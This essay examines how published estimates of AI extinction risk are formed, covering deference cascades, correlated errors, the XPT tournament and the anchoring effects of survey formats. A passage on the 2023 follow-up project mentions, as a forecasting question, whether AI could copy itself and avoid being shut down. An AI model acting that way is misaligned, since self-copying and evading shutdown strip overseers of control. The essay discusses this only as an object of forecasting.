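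His main evidence is a series of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to wipe out humanity. Two years later he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power creating an AI that would rewrite its own code and soon take over the world. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

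Garfinkel acknowledged that he chose these examples because they were unfavourable. He later conceded that he should have explained how he found them and done more to defend his conclusion about deference, but he still thought the examples suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also argued that inventing an idea doesn't make someone the best judge of whether it is true. A pioneer has had longer to think about the idea, but may be attached to it, or may have believed it early because they tend to believe things too readily.

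In the discussion below the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that anyone who breaks new ground will make some bad predictions, and that people with cleaner records have often predicted very little. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give the corrected view substantial weight. In his illustration, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of some key claims and everyone else in the field is 10% sure. Ngo halves the 90% to 45% and gives it a weight of 30%:

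0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%.

Ngo thought a factor of two would not matter for most decisions about funding AI safety research, and that learning from Yudkowsky's ideas was more important than settling on a number. But a factor of two is the difference between a p(doom) of 10% and one of 20%. Another participant pointed out that accepting Yudkowsky's confidence without correction would have far larger effects. If AI is 99.99% certain to destroy humanity, preventing an extinction-level pandemic is worth only a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be, because humanity would almost certainly be destroyed anyway.

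Garfinkel suggests giving a lot of weight to the average view of intelligent people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk, instead of following one famous person. He calls this better but still far from ideal, since some of them deserve more weight than others and the group may overestimate the risk because of self-selection. People who think the danger is negligible seldom spend years studying it. Carlsmith similarly describes his own friends and colleagues as "*heavily* selected" for being concerned. Garfinkel's own estimate for this century was in the low to middle single digits, which he called "still extremely high".

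He also worried about what he called deference cascades, in which people are influenced by others who have themselves deferred to Yudkowsky. He cited the strong reaction to the 2022 essay, which contained no significant new arguments, as evidence that Yudkowsky's opinions influence people apart from his arguments.

### How deference counts an opinion twice

Suppose four equally well-informed people publish estimates one after another. Anna privately thinks the risk is 10%, while Bilal, Chen and Dora each think it is 1%. Anna goes first and has nobody to defer to, so she publishes 10%. Each of the others publishes the midpoint between their own view and the average of the estimates published so far.

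They average the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), which stops the largest percentage from dominating. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 1% is 1 to 99. Averaging the log-odds of two estimates is the same as multiplying their odds and taking the square root. Bilal's average is 1 to √(9 × 99), or about 1 to 30, so he publishes 3.2%. Chen first averages Anna's and Bilal's published figures, then averages the result with his own 1%. Dora does the same with three published figures.

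| Speaker | Private estimate | Published if Anna speaks first | Published if Anna speaks last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 10% | 3.2% |
| Bilal | 1% | 3.2% | 1% |
| Chen | 1% | 2.4% | 1% |
| Dora | 1% | 2.1% | 1% |
| Average in log-odds | 1.8% | 3.6% | 1.3% |

If the four are equally good judges, the best summary of what they know is the average of their private estimates, 1.8%. A journalist who averages the published figures gets 3.6% if Anna speaks first and 1.3% if she speaks last, even though each person has the same knowledge in both cases.

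The high figure comes from counting Anna's opinion more than once. Her opinion makes up all of her own estimate, half of Bilal's, and part of Chen's and Dora's, so it gets about 55% of the weight in the journalist's average, when a quarter would be fair. Dora's private estimate gets only 12.5%.

Yet deferring was reasonable. By listening to the others, Dora moved from 1% to 2.1%, much closer to the 1.8% that all the private estimates support. Chen's estimate also improved. The journalist, who treats the four published figures as separate opinions, ends up further from 1.8% than Dora's original 1%. In this example the journalist would have done better to copy Dora's final figure, because it already takes the other three published figures into account.

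Unlike these four, real estimators don't all defer by half. They have also seen different figures, and few explain what they did. A journalist who knew the order and the rule could work backwards to the private estimates, but nobody can do that for a typical list of p(doom) figures.

### Information cascades

In 1992, economists published two papers on how a group can go wrong even when everyone in it reasons well. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Abhijit Banerjee imagines 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. General opinion very slightly favours A, but each person also has a private tip, and 99 of the 100 tips favour B. The one person with a tip for A happens to choose first and picks A. The second person has a tip for B but can infer that the first had a tip for A. The two tips cancel out, so the second person follows general opinion and also picks A. That choice reveals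 nothing about the second person's tip, so the third is in the same position and picks A too. All 100 end up in A, although nearly all the group's information favoured B.

Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the same process in the other paper and called it an informational cascade. Each person relies on opinions stated earlier, so later opinions add little new evidence. Experimenters often study cascades using an urn that is equally likely to contain 80% red balls or 80% blue ones. People take turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which colour they think is more common.

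Drawing one red ball makes a mostly red urn four times as likely as a mostly blue one. Suppose the first two people both draw red and say "red". The odds are now 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, in favour of red. If the third person draws a blue ball, the odds fall to 4 to 1, which still favours red, so the third person says "red" too. Everyone after that does the same, whatever they draw. Even if a hundred people agree, their agreement reflects only the first two draws. If the first two people disagree, their evidence cancels and the next two start from even odds. Eventually a pair will agree, and there is a 1 in 17 chance, about 6%, that they will be wrong and everyone will follow them. If all 100 people had announced the colour of their own ball, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

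Richardson and colleagues point out that once a consensus is strong enough to make people ignore their own evidence, it no longer shows what evidence they have. People don't always notice this. In one of the earlier experiments the researchers review, participants were as willing to follow a unanimous group whose members had heard one another's answers as one whose members had answered in private. When other participants saw both arrangements and had to say whether one was more informative, between 35% and 40% favored each, and a quarter saw no difference.

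The researchers caution against concluding that people are always so naive. In an experiment with coloured balls, participants have little reason to suspect that one speaker is swaying another. In real groups, listeners may use what they know about friendships, rivalries and status to judge who is sincere. Influence can also make a consensus more reliable, for example when the first speakers are the only experts. If Carlsmith's calculation is much better than most people's guesses, a chain of people deferring to it may be more accurate than the same people guessing on their own.

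A p(doom) figure also reveals more about the speaker's private view than a choice between red and blue does. If someone with a low private estimate moves from 1% to 3% after hearing 10%, the 3% still shows that they disagree. In Banerjee's restaurant example, the second person's tip is lost completely. So the p(doom) figures probably aren't a pure cascade in which later speakers add nothing. But rounding hides some of the differences between people, and a list that groups everyone between 5% and 20% hides more. Someone reading a list of p(doom) figures also generally can't work out which ones contain no new evidence, whereas the people in these models can, because they know the order of the announcements.

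### What twenty correlated estimates are worth

Estimates can overlap even without deference, because a mistake in shared evidence affects everyone who uses it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) identifies a possible mistake of this kind. One leading argument for AI risk depends on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals would find it useful to gain power. Thorstad argues that none of the leading defences establishes a version of the thesis strong enough to support the fear that AI will disempower humanity.

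Carlsmith's estimate depends heavily on this idea. If Thorstad is right, the estimate is too high, and so is every other estimate that relies on the same argument. Bengio's recipe depends less on it, because it includes people who deliberately tell an AI to do something catastrophic. His figure and Carlsmith's therefore share some possible errors but not all.

In 1985, the decision theorists Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out how much such overlap reduces the value of a group's opinion. In the simplest case, there are *n* equally accurate estimates, and the errors in any two of them have the same correlation, ρ (rho). A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that everybody makes exactly the same error. If one estimate has an error variance (its typical squared error) of σ², the average of all *n* has a variance of

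σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*.

The average of *m* fully independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements, the number of fully independent estimates that would carry as much information:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

For 20 estimates with a correlation of 0.5, *m* is 20/10.5, or about 1.9, so together they are about as informative as two independent estimates. Asking more people barely helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this example. The last row uses 2,778, the number of researchers who took part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

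| Number of estimates | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 2,778 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

A large survey can measure precisely what researchers think while providing much less evidence about whether they are right. If the correlation between any two respondents' opinions is only 0.1, the opinions of 2,778 people provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones.

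Nobody knows how strongly the errors in p(doom) figures are correlated, because measuring an error requires knowing the right answer. Close agreement doesn't prove that the correlation is high, since people would also agree if they were all nearly right. Errors can also be highly correlated within groups that disagree widely with each other. For example, if 20 estimators form two camps of ten, with an error correlation of 0.8 within each camp and none between them, each camp is worth about 1.2 independent judgements. All 20 people together are then worth about 2.4, no matter how far apart the two camps are.

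The formula also assumes that everyone is equally accurate. If one person has found a decisive argument that the others missed, that person's estimate may deserve more weight than all the rest combined. This is a good reason to ask people for their arguments as well as their numbers.

### Publishing both numbers

Deference helps the person who defers but causes problems for anyone who later collects the estimates. People can avoid those problems by publishing their independent impression beside their all-things-considered estimate. Dora would publish "1% on my own reasoning, 2.1% after allowing for other people's views". She could still act on the 2.1%, and the journalist could average the four independent impressions to get 1.8%, regardless of the order in which people spoke.

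Such labels are rare, but If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* presents Hinton's figure of more than 50% as his personal estimate, distinguishing it from the lower figure he reached by deferring to others.

Forecasters would also have to judge the two kinds of number separately. Ngo warned that comparing track records without this distinction favours people who state only their all-things-considered views. They look moderate and well calibrated next to people who say what their own reasoning implies, so others start deferring to them, even though their views may themselves come from deferring to others. The people who contributed the original reasoning then lose influence because their figures look extreme.

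The two kinds of estimate are hard to separate. When Carlsmith chose the probabilities in his report, he tried "hazily" to allow for general doubts, including the narrow selection of people he talks to. Even his 5%, with six stated inputs and pages of reasons, is therefore a mixture of the two, and he might find it difficult to say what it would have been without that allowance. Separate figures also would not remove the correlation that comes from shared evidence, since everyone's independent impression could depend on the same faulty premise.

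The practice also relies on people knowing where their estimates came from. Mei, whose 10% came largely from a headline, might sincerely give it as both numbers.

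## The view that there is little agreement to explain

The four estimates that Axios quoted together in September 2026, from Hinton, Musk, Amodei and Hubinger, all came from people who had publicly said they were worried about AI. A journalist who had picked David Thorstad and Roman Yampolskiy instead would have reported one in five million and 99%. Perhaps estimates of AI risk only seem to converge because people keep quoting the same part of a very wide range.

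The same thing can happen with the results of a single study. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reported in one sentence that a tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. That was the median among AI experts in the tournament, the XPT. The sentence leaves out the median of 0.38% among superforecasters, who made up more than half of the participants.

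### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts included 32 AI specialists, 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity, and specialists in biological, nuclear and climate risks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, and later exchanged arguments with the other group. They had to give written reasons for their forecasts.

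The organisers rewarded participants for persuading others and predicting their forecasts. They also paid for correct predictions of smaller events on the way to a catastrophe, as Astral Codex Ten explains. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) makes the case for reciprocal scoring, which scores people on how well they predict others' forecasts. Suppose a superforecaster thinks the risk is 0.1% but predicts that the experts' median will be 4%. If the median turns out to be 3%, the prediction scores well, whatever the superforecaster's own estimate.

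The two groups' medians for human extinction caused by AI were:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |

The groups agreed much more about 2100 than about 2030. Most famous p(doom) figures have a distant deadline or none, so they may make people seem to agree more about the next few years than they do.

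### What the medians hide

Even the gap between the groups is small compared with the differences within them. A blogger who analysed the raw data found that the highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest, not counting the superforecasters who answered exactly zero.

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analyzed all 163 answers that experts and superforecasters gave to the question about AI. Seven answers were zero, and Grilo converted the rest to yearly risks. The middle 90% of these ran from about 0.000001% to 0.6% a year, or from about one in a million to 37% over the whole period to 2100.

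A median conceals disagreement because it depends only on the middle answer. If five people say one in a billion, one in a million, 0.38%, 5% and 60%, their median is 0.38%. It would also be 0.38% if their answers were 0.36%, 0.37%, 0.38%, 0.39% and 0.40%. The confidence intervals that researchers publish with a median reveal little about the disagreement, because they describe how precisely the survey has estimated the median. They can be narrow even when individual forecasts are very far apart. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement remarked that the XPT's intervals for total extinction risk looked narrow, with upper ends only two to five times the lower ends.

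The mean doesn't solve the problem, because two kinds of mean can both correctly summarize the same answers and still differ widely. In Grilo's data, the arithmetic mean for yearly risk from AI is 22 times the geometric mean, which averages the answers by their ratios.

The range of eleven orders of magnitude may exaggerate the disagreement. Someone who answers one in a billion and someone who answers one in a million both mean that doom almost certainly won't happen, and neither could easily defend their number against the other's. Disagreement among the higher estimates is harder to dismiss. Leaving aside two outliers, the 29 AI experts in the blogger's analysis were spread roughly evenly from one in a thousand to near certainty, and people at opposite ends of that range would want very different things from a government.

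The 15 generalists, a small group who study the same subject, came closest to a consensus. Their answers for 2100 differed by only one or two orders of magnitude, with no real outliers, but they too were deeply divided about 2030.

### Four months of argument

The debate did little to bring the groups' views closer together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) calls this puzzling if participants were methodically weighing the evidence. It makes more sense if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when forecasting distant dates because nobody could soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk, so they may have thought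 their views were more widely shared than they were.

Participants gave more mundane explanations. The two groups had been working for months by the time they met, and nobody had to post in the forum. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the question in the meantime. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Some answers were careless, including one forecast that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live.

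The smaller follow-up project, in 2023, makes it harder to blame the lack of agreement on poor engagement. Its 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics held discussions for eight weeks, according to a report that Hadshar, one of the project's researchers, helped to write. The typical worried participant spent 31 hours on the project and the typical sceptic 80, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4.

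The researchers also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Their deeper disagreement was about how the world works. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. In the XPT, too, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease, which suggests that part of the difference had nothing to do with AI.

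Yet the same 22 people agreed on much. Both sides thought AI would probably surpass people at almost all economically useful mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). The sceptics put the chance of a wider range of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. They differed mainly about timing. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

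There is similar agreement about smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. So the claim that there is little agreement holds for extinction or collapse this century, but not for AI's dangers in general.

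### What the first results settled

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts on these questions with the outcomes. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results AI systems achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

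| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on these questions, but across all 38 the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for example. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change.

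The researchers found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. If the more accurate forecasters had all been worried about extinction, or all unworried, the others would have had a reason to move towards their view.

The results for AI still matter for the superforecasters' 0.38% because that figure depended partly on their doubts that advanced AI would arrive soon. They gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI existed, compared with the experts' 9%. When asked to assume that such AI would exist by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk. Faster progress is therefore a reason for them to raise their figure, though it doesn't show how dangerous the resulting systems will be.

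### Who joins the field and who gives a number

If estimates are so scattered, the clusters that do exist may come from people sorting themselves into groups. At a summit for people working on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That is about eight times the XPT AI experts' median for extinction, though the summit figure also covers disempowerment. People with much lower estimates had less reason to attend, so the median could be this high without attendees copying one another.

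A second filter is that sceptics often refuse to give a number. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, for example, called extinction "pretty unlikely" without giving a probability. Suppose that half of 100 well-informed people think the risk is 10% and the other half think it is one in 100,000. If 40 of the worried people publish their estimates and only five of the others do, 40 of the 45 published figures will be 10%, and readers will see almost complete agreement in a group that is evenly split.

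People who commission surveys also affect which opinions become numbers. In 2025 the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts from business, government and universities about global risks. They ranked harm from AI fifth among risks for the next ten years, mostly because of job losses and military misuse. The Forum's report didn't mention human extinction, so it produced no p(doom) figure to quote.

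For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people to find out what separates the camps, and got 111 responses, mostly from academic researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with technical terms, but did not give a probability. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also thought people generally overstated those risks.

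Respondents who knew more about AI safety tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves, agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers (0.23 squared).

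Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Worry could also lead people to learn the vocabulary. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship that funded the survey. They were the most familiar with the terms and the most worried, so they could account for much of the correlation between the two.

In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to establish that the readings had any effect. One passage is a weak test, and only 87 people reached that part of the survey. Still, if people were sceptical mainly because they didn't know the arguments, one would expect a clearer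 shift.

Once camps exist, a person's p(doom) can show which one they belong to. Isaac King argued this in a LessWrong post urging people to stop using the term. A commenter in another discussion there said that people with a high p(doom) advise others to ignore anyone with a low one, and vice versa. Those who disagree then leave or keep quiet, and the remaining estimates move closer together without anyone changing their mind. This is plausible, but the evidence is anecdotal, and a group that had reached similar conclusions from the same arguments would look much the same from outside.

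### Whether to give a number at all

Some critics think people should stop publishing these probabilities. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that the estimates are too uncertain, and rest on too little evidence, to guide policy. A forecaster's success on other questions doesn't make up for the lack of evidence. Anyone can check whether events a forecaster called 75% likely happen about 75% of the time, but checking one-in-a-million forecasts would take millions of forecasts.

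King also complained that the term is ambiguous. One LessWrong commenter illustrated this by imagining two people at a party who each have a set of numbers but tell each other only the average. Both say "seven" and conclude that they agree, though their sets might not share a single number. Before they spoke, they were at least aware that they didn't know each other's numbers.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the smallest policy they think would prevent extinction than trade these figures. A listener would learn more about how they think AI works, but commenters asked who was supposed to carry out the policy and pointed out that most policies reduce a risk without removing it. Someone who thinks a treaty would cut the risk from 20% to 5% needs those two numbers to explain why the treaty is worth having.

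Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the XPT, defends publishing such estimates in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that people who debate AI policy already assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large they think it is. Published estimates let them say that they are much more or much less worried than a known group, and explain why. He compares this with inflation forecasts, which economists have collected since the 1960s.

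Karger concedes that nobody knows how to get reliable estimates of very small probabilities, and that the experts and superforecasters might both be wrong. But his argument doesn't require accurate figures, only figures that show where people disagree, and a full set of answers shows this far better than a median. Single figures are also easily misquoted. In the interview, Karger gives the XPT's estimates of extinction by AI from memory as 6% and 1%, which were the medians for extinction from all causes.

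### Recent changes of mind

Revised estimates might show whether people are moving towards the headline figures. One of the best-documented revisions is by the blogger Liam Robins. *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025) set out a low estimate. A year later, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) gave that earlier estimate as 3.38% and explained how it rose to a figure within Hinton's 10–20%.

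Robins's independent impression, built from eleven claims about AI, had risen only from 37.5% to 42.2%. The rest of the increase came from a change in how much to defer to others. In 2025, Robins had cut the estimate by a factor of more than ten, partly because AI developers and government officials seemed unworried. By 2026 many of them were warning of disaster, and Robins dropped that discount. The new estimate gives 60% of the weight to the median superforecaster, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.88%:

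0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% ≈ 17.4%.

Applying the previous year's overall discount to the new independent impression would have given Robins about 4%, and averaging the log-odds with the same weights would have given about 5%. Robins admits that the weight and the method are largely arbitrary. Experts' warnings clearly influenced this revision, but nothing in the post suggests that Robins was aiming for their number. The result falls among the famous figures only because Robins chose one kind of average over another.

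Other recent estimates haven't all moved the same way relative to the headline figures. Amodei gave a range of 10–25% in 2023 and 25% in 2025. Superforecasters as a group have hardly moved. In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters gave a median of 2.13% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. In the 2026 panel, the figure was 2.4%, despite four years of unexpectedly fast progress. The panels may have had different members, so the figures don't prove that individuals kept the same estimates, but they give no sign that superforecasters are drifting towards 10%.

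### Whether stubbornness counts against anchoring

The lack of convergence in the XPT is evidence against other people's numbers having a strong influence, unless they mostly affect first estimates. That could explain why the experts kept to their estimates. It explains the superforecasters' results less well, because fewer of them came from circles where AI risk estimates were common. The organisers' list of earlier estimates may have been the first that some of them had seen, yet the superforecasters' median ended up far below most of the figures on it. Anchoring could still explain this if they already had a lower anchor, such as a habit of giving small probabilities to dramatic events, but counting any earlier belief as an anchor would make the theory fit every possible result.

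Simple copying also does not easily explain the forecasts about nuclear war. Toby Ord's well-known estimate of existential risk from nuclear war is 0.1% over a century. The XPT's nuclear experts gave a median of 0.55% for extinction by 2100, more than five times as high, even though extinction is a narrower outcome. The superforecasters' median was 0.074%, close to Ord's figure, but their forecast for AI was far below his 10%. Anyone who argues that the superforecasters copied Ord would have to explain why they did so for nuclear war but not for AI.

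None of this rules out a weaker pull. Suppose a superforecaster would have said 0.03% after seeing no other estimates, but moved halfway towards 5%, measured in ratios. The result would be

√(0.03% × 5%) ≈ 0.39%,

almost exactly the superforecasters' actual median. A published figure could therefore have made their typical estimate 13 times higher and still left it looking independent. Wide scatter doesn't exclude this either, because people who start very far apart can all move towards the same number and remain far apart.

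The scatter also does not explain why the 15 generalists gave similar estimates for 2100. They had read much of the same work, chosen the same unusual career and probably heard one another's figures, and any of these could have made their estimates similar.

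## Whether the numbers people are shown change their estimates

Only an experiment can show what people would have said if they had seen a different number, or none. The wheel-of-fortune study was such an experiment, on estimates of the share of United Nations members that are African. The closest evidence on human extinction comes from surveys that changed what people saw before they answered, though they usually changed several things at once.

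### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute also put some of the questions from its XPT forecasting tournament to 912 college graduates. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, describes them as largely from the UK and the US. When the survey asked for percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the medians of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and the experts (6% and 3%). In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalls wondering whether the institute had learned anything from its specialists that it couldn't have learned from random people on the internet.

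The researchers then went back to people from the same sample and showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents had to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after ten examples | Size of the fall |
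|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

With about eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. A government that took the first estimate seriously would treat AI as one of its most urgent problems, while one that took the second seriously would have more reason to worry about lightning than about AI.

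titotal points out that at least one of the two answers must be wrong by orders of magnitude. The smallest possible error is easy to work out. The AI medians differ by a factor of 600,000, so the best case is that the truth lies midway between them in ratio terms, at about 1 in 39,000. Each median would then be wrong by a factor of √600,000, or about 775. If the truth is anywhere else, one of them is even further off.

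### Why the answers fell so far

The fall is far too big to be noise, but the follow-up differed from the original survey in several ways. People saw ten examples, most of them had presumably never compared extinction with lightning before, and they answered in odds, on a form that made tiny probabilities easy to enter. Giving the same answer as a percentage would mean typing 0.0000033%. Any of these changes could have lowered the estimates, and because they all happened together, the surveys can't show how much each contributed.

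titotal's explanation is anchoring, and it works in both directions. The words "1 in" call to mind lotteries and other very unlikely things, and the examples reinforce this. Percentages in everyday life are nearly always between 1 and 100, so a question that asks for one may pull people towards answers above 1%. On this view the 2% is no more natural than the 1 in 30 million, and the survey has no neutral version to compare them with.

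Karger gives an example of how high a "low" percentage can be. A New York Times podcaster asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan claimed to be an optimist and, when asked whether that meant zero, replied, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." That is about one in seven, close to the estimate for every danger combined from Ord, who wrote a book to raise the alarm.

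Answers in words are no easier to interpret. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause the end of the human race. The question had no deadline, which explains some, but probably not all, of the difference from a median estimate of 2% by 2100.

The institute later repeated the survey with the least likely examples removed. Several respondents chose the lowest number on whatever list they saw. Karger suggests that these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may only be trying to convey that they think the risk is very low.

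If the second reading is right, the number people give is hardly an estimate. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is about as unlikely as anything could be would answer 1 in 10 million if the list ended with a newborn becoming president, and 1 in 300,000 if it ended with lightning. The second answer is 33 times higher, although the person's opinion hasn't changed. Asked to fill in a percentage without a list, the same person might answer 1%.

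This would also explain why the public's first answers looked so much like the specialists'. A person who wants to say "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" has only a few convenient percentages to choose from, and most of them are close to a published p(doom).

### When an example helps

The ten examples contain information, unlike the number on a wheel of fortune. Few people have a feel for a probability of one in a million, and learning that lightning kills one person in 300,000 gives them a better idea of how small a probability can be.

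In the same interview, Karger tried this on the host, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking for the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After Karger gave the figure for lightning, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and changed the answer to one in 70,000. The correct figure is around one in 50,000, so the estimate went from at least 20 times too low to about 1.4 times too low.

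The lightning figure helped because Rodriguez had a reason to think stings were the more common cause of death. Nobody has a comparable reason for thinking human extinction is more or less likely than death by lightning. The examples help people understand what small probabilities mean but not which one to choose for extinction, so anchoring could still strongly affect their estimates.

Low numbers can also mislead people who have enough information to work out the answer. Suppose an outcome can happen in five ways, no two of which can happen together, and each has a probability of 8%. Its total probability is 40%. Yet people who see the five small numbers tend to judge the outcome less likely than people who don't, a result known as the unlikelihood effect. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (2024) reanalysed the original experiments and found that much of the effect came from a small group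 who gave extremely low answers. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, who wrote the paper, suspected that this group had misunderstood the numbers.

A small group of confused respondents can't explain the institute's result in the same way. A few extreme answers can drag down an average, but a median of 1 in 30 million means that at least half of the respondents gave that answer or a lower one.

Researchers can find out which format works best by asking about rare events whose frequency is known. When Karger spoke in September 2024, the institute had begun a large experiment to do this, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov. Participants give low and middling probabilities in different ways, and the researchers check their accuracy, which lets them test whether examples improve estimates or merely anchor them. With a few hundred people's forecasts collected, some methods were already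 producing more accurate answers than others, though Karger didn't know whether this would last. Even a format that helps people estimate the risks of lightning and falling fridges may not help them with an event that has never happened.

### Whether experts would move as much

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results, titotal asked whether the experts' high estimates might also result from the percentage format. An institute employee replied that most experts already had considered views, and that superforecasters are more comfortable with both percentages and odds. The employee also admitted that the size of the format's effect on the public had surprised the whole team.

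titotal agreed that experts would move less than the public, and superforecasters less still. The difficulty is that "less than 600,000-fold" can still be an enormous amount. In titotal's illustration, a switch to odds lowers the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000. Applied to the XPT medians for AI, this would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% into 1 in 263,000 and the experts' 3% into 1 in 333,000. The best-known finding of the tournament, that experts were about eight times as worried as superforecasters, would vanish, and the superforecasters would be slightly the more worried of the two.

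Neither side had data on experts or superforecasters, because the institute had not tried the odds format on them by September 2024, although Karger said it might. The result titotal relies on came from people who had probably given the subject little thought, while the employee's case rests on a plausible guess about people who had thought about it a lot.

The commenters also disagreed about which part of the follow-up had mattered. titotal expected asking for odds to produce much lower answers even with hardly any examples. Another commenter thought the examples of rare events had more influence, and offered to bet on it. They suggested two new versions of the survey to settle the question. One would ask for percentages but show rare events, such as a 0.0003% chance of dying from lightning. The other would ask for odds but show common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five and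 a 1 in 100 chance of dying in a car accident. If the examples matter most, the first version would produce tiny estimates and the second large ones, and if the odds format matters most, the reverse would happen.

There is some evidence that published figures influence experts' estimates. Karger, who followed the tournament's debates as they happened, describes exchanges in which an expert said they had based their forecasts on Ord's book, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. These experts had evidently not formed their own view on the question, whatever they knew about their own field.

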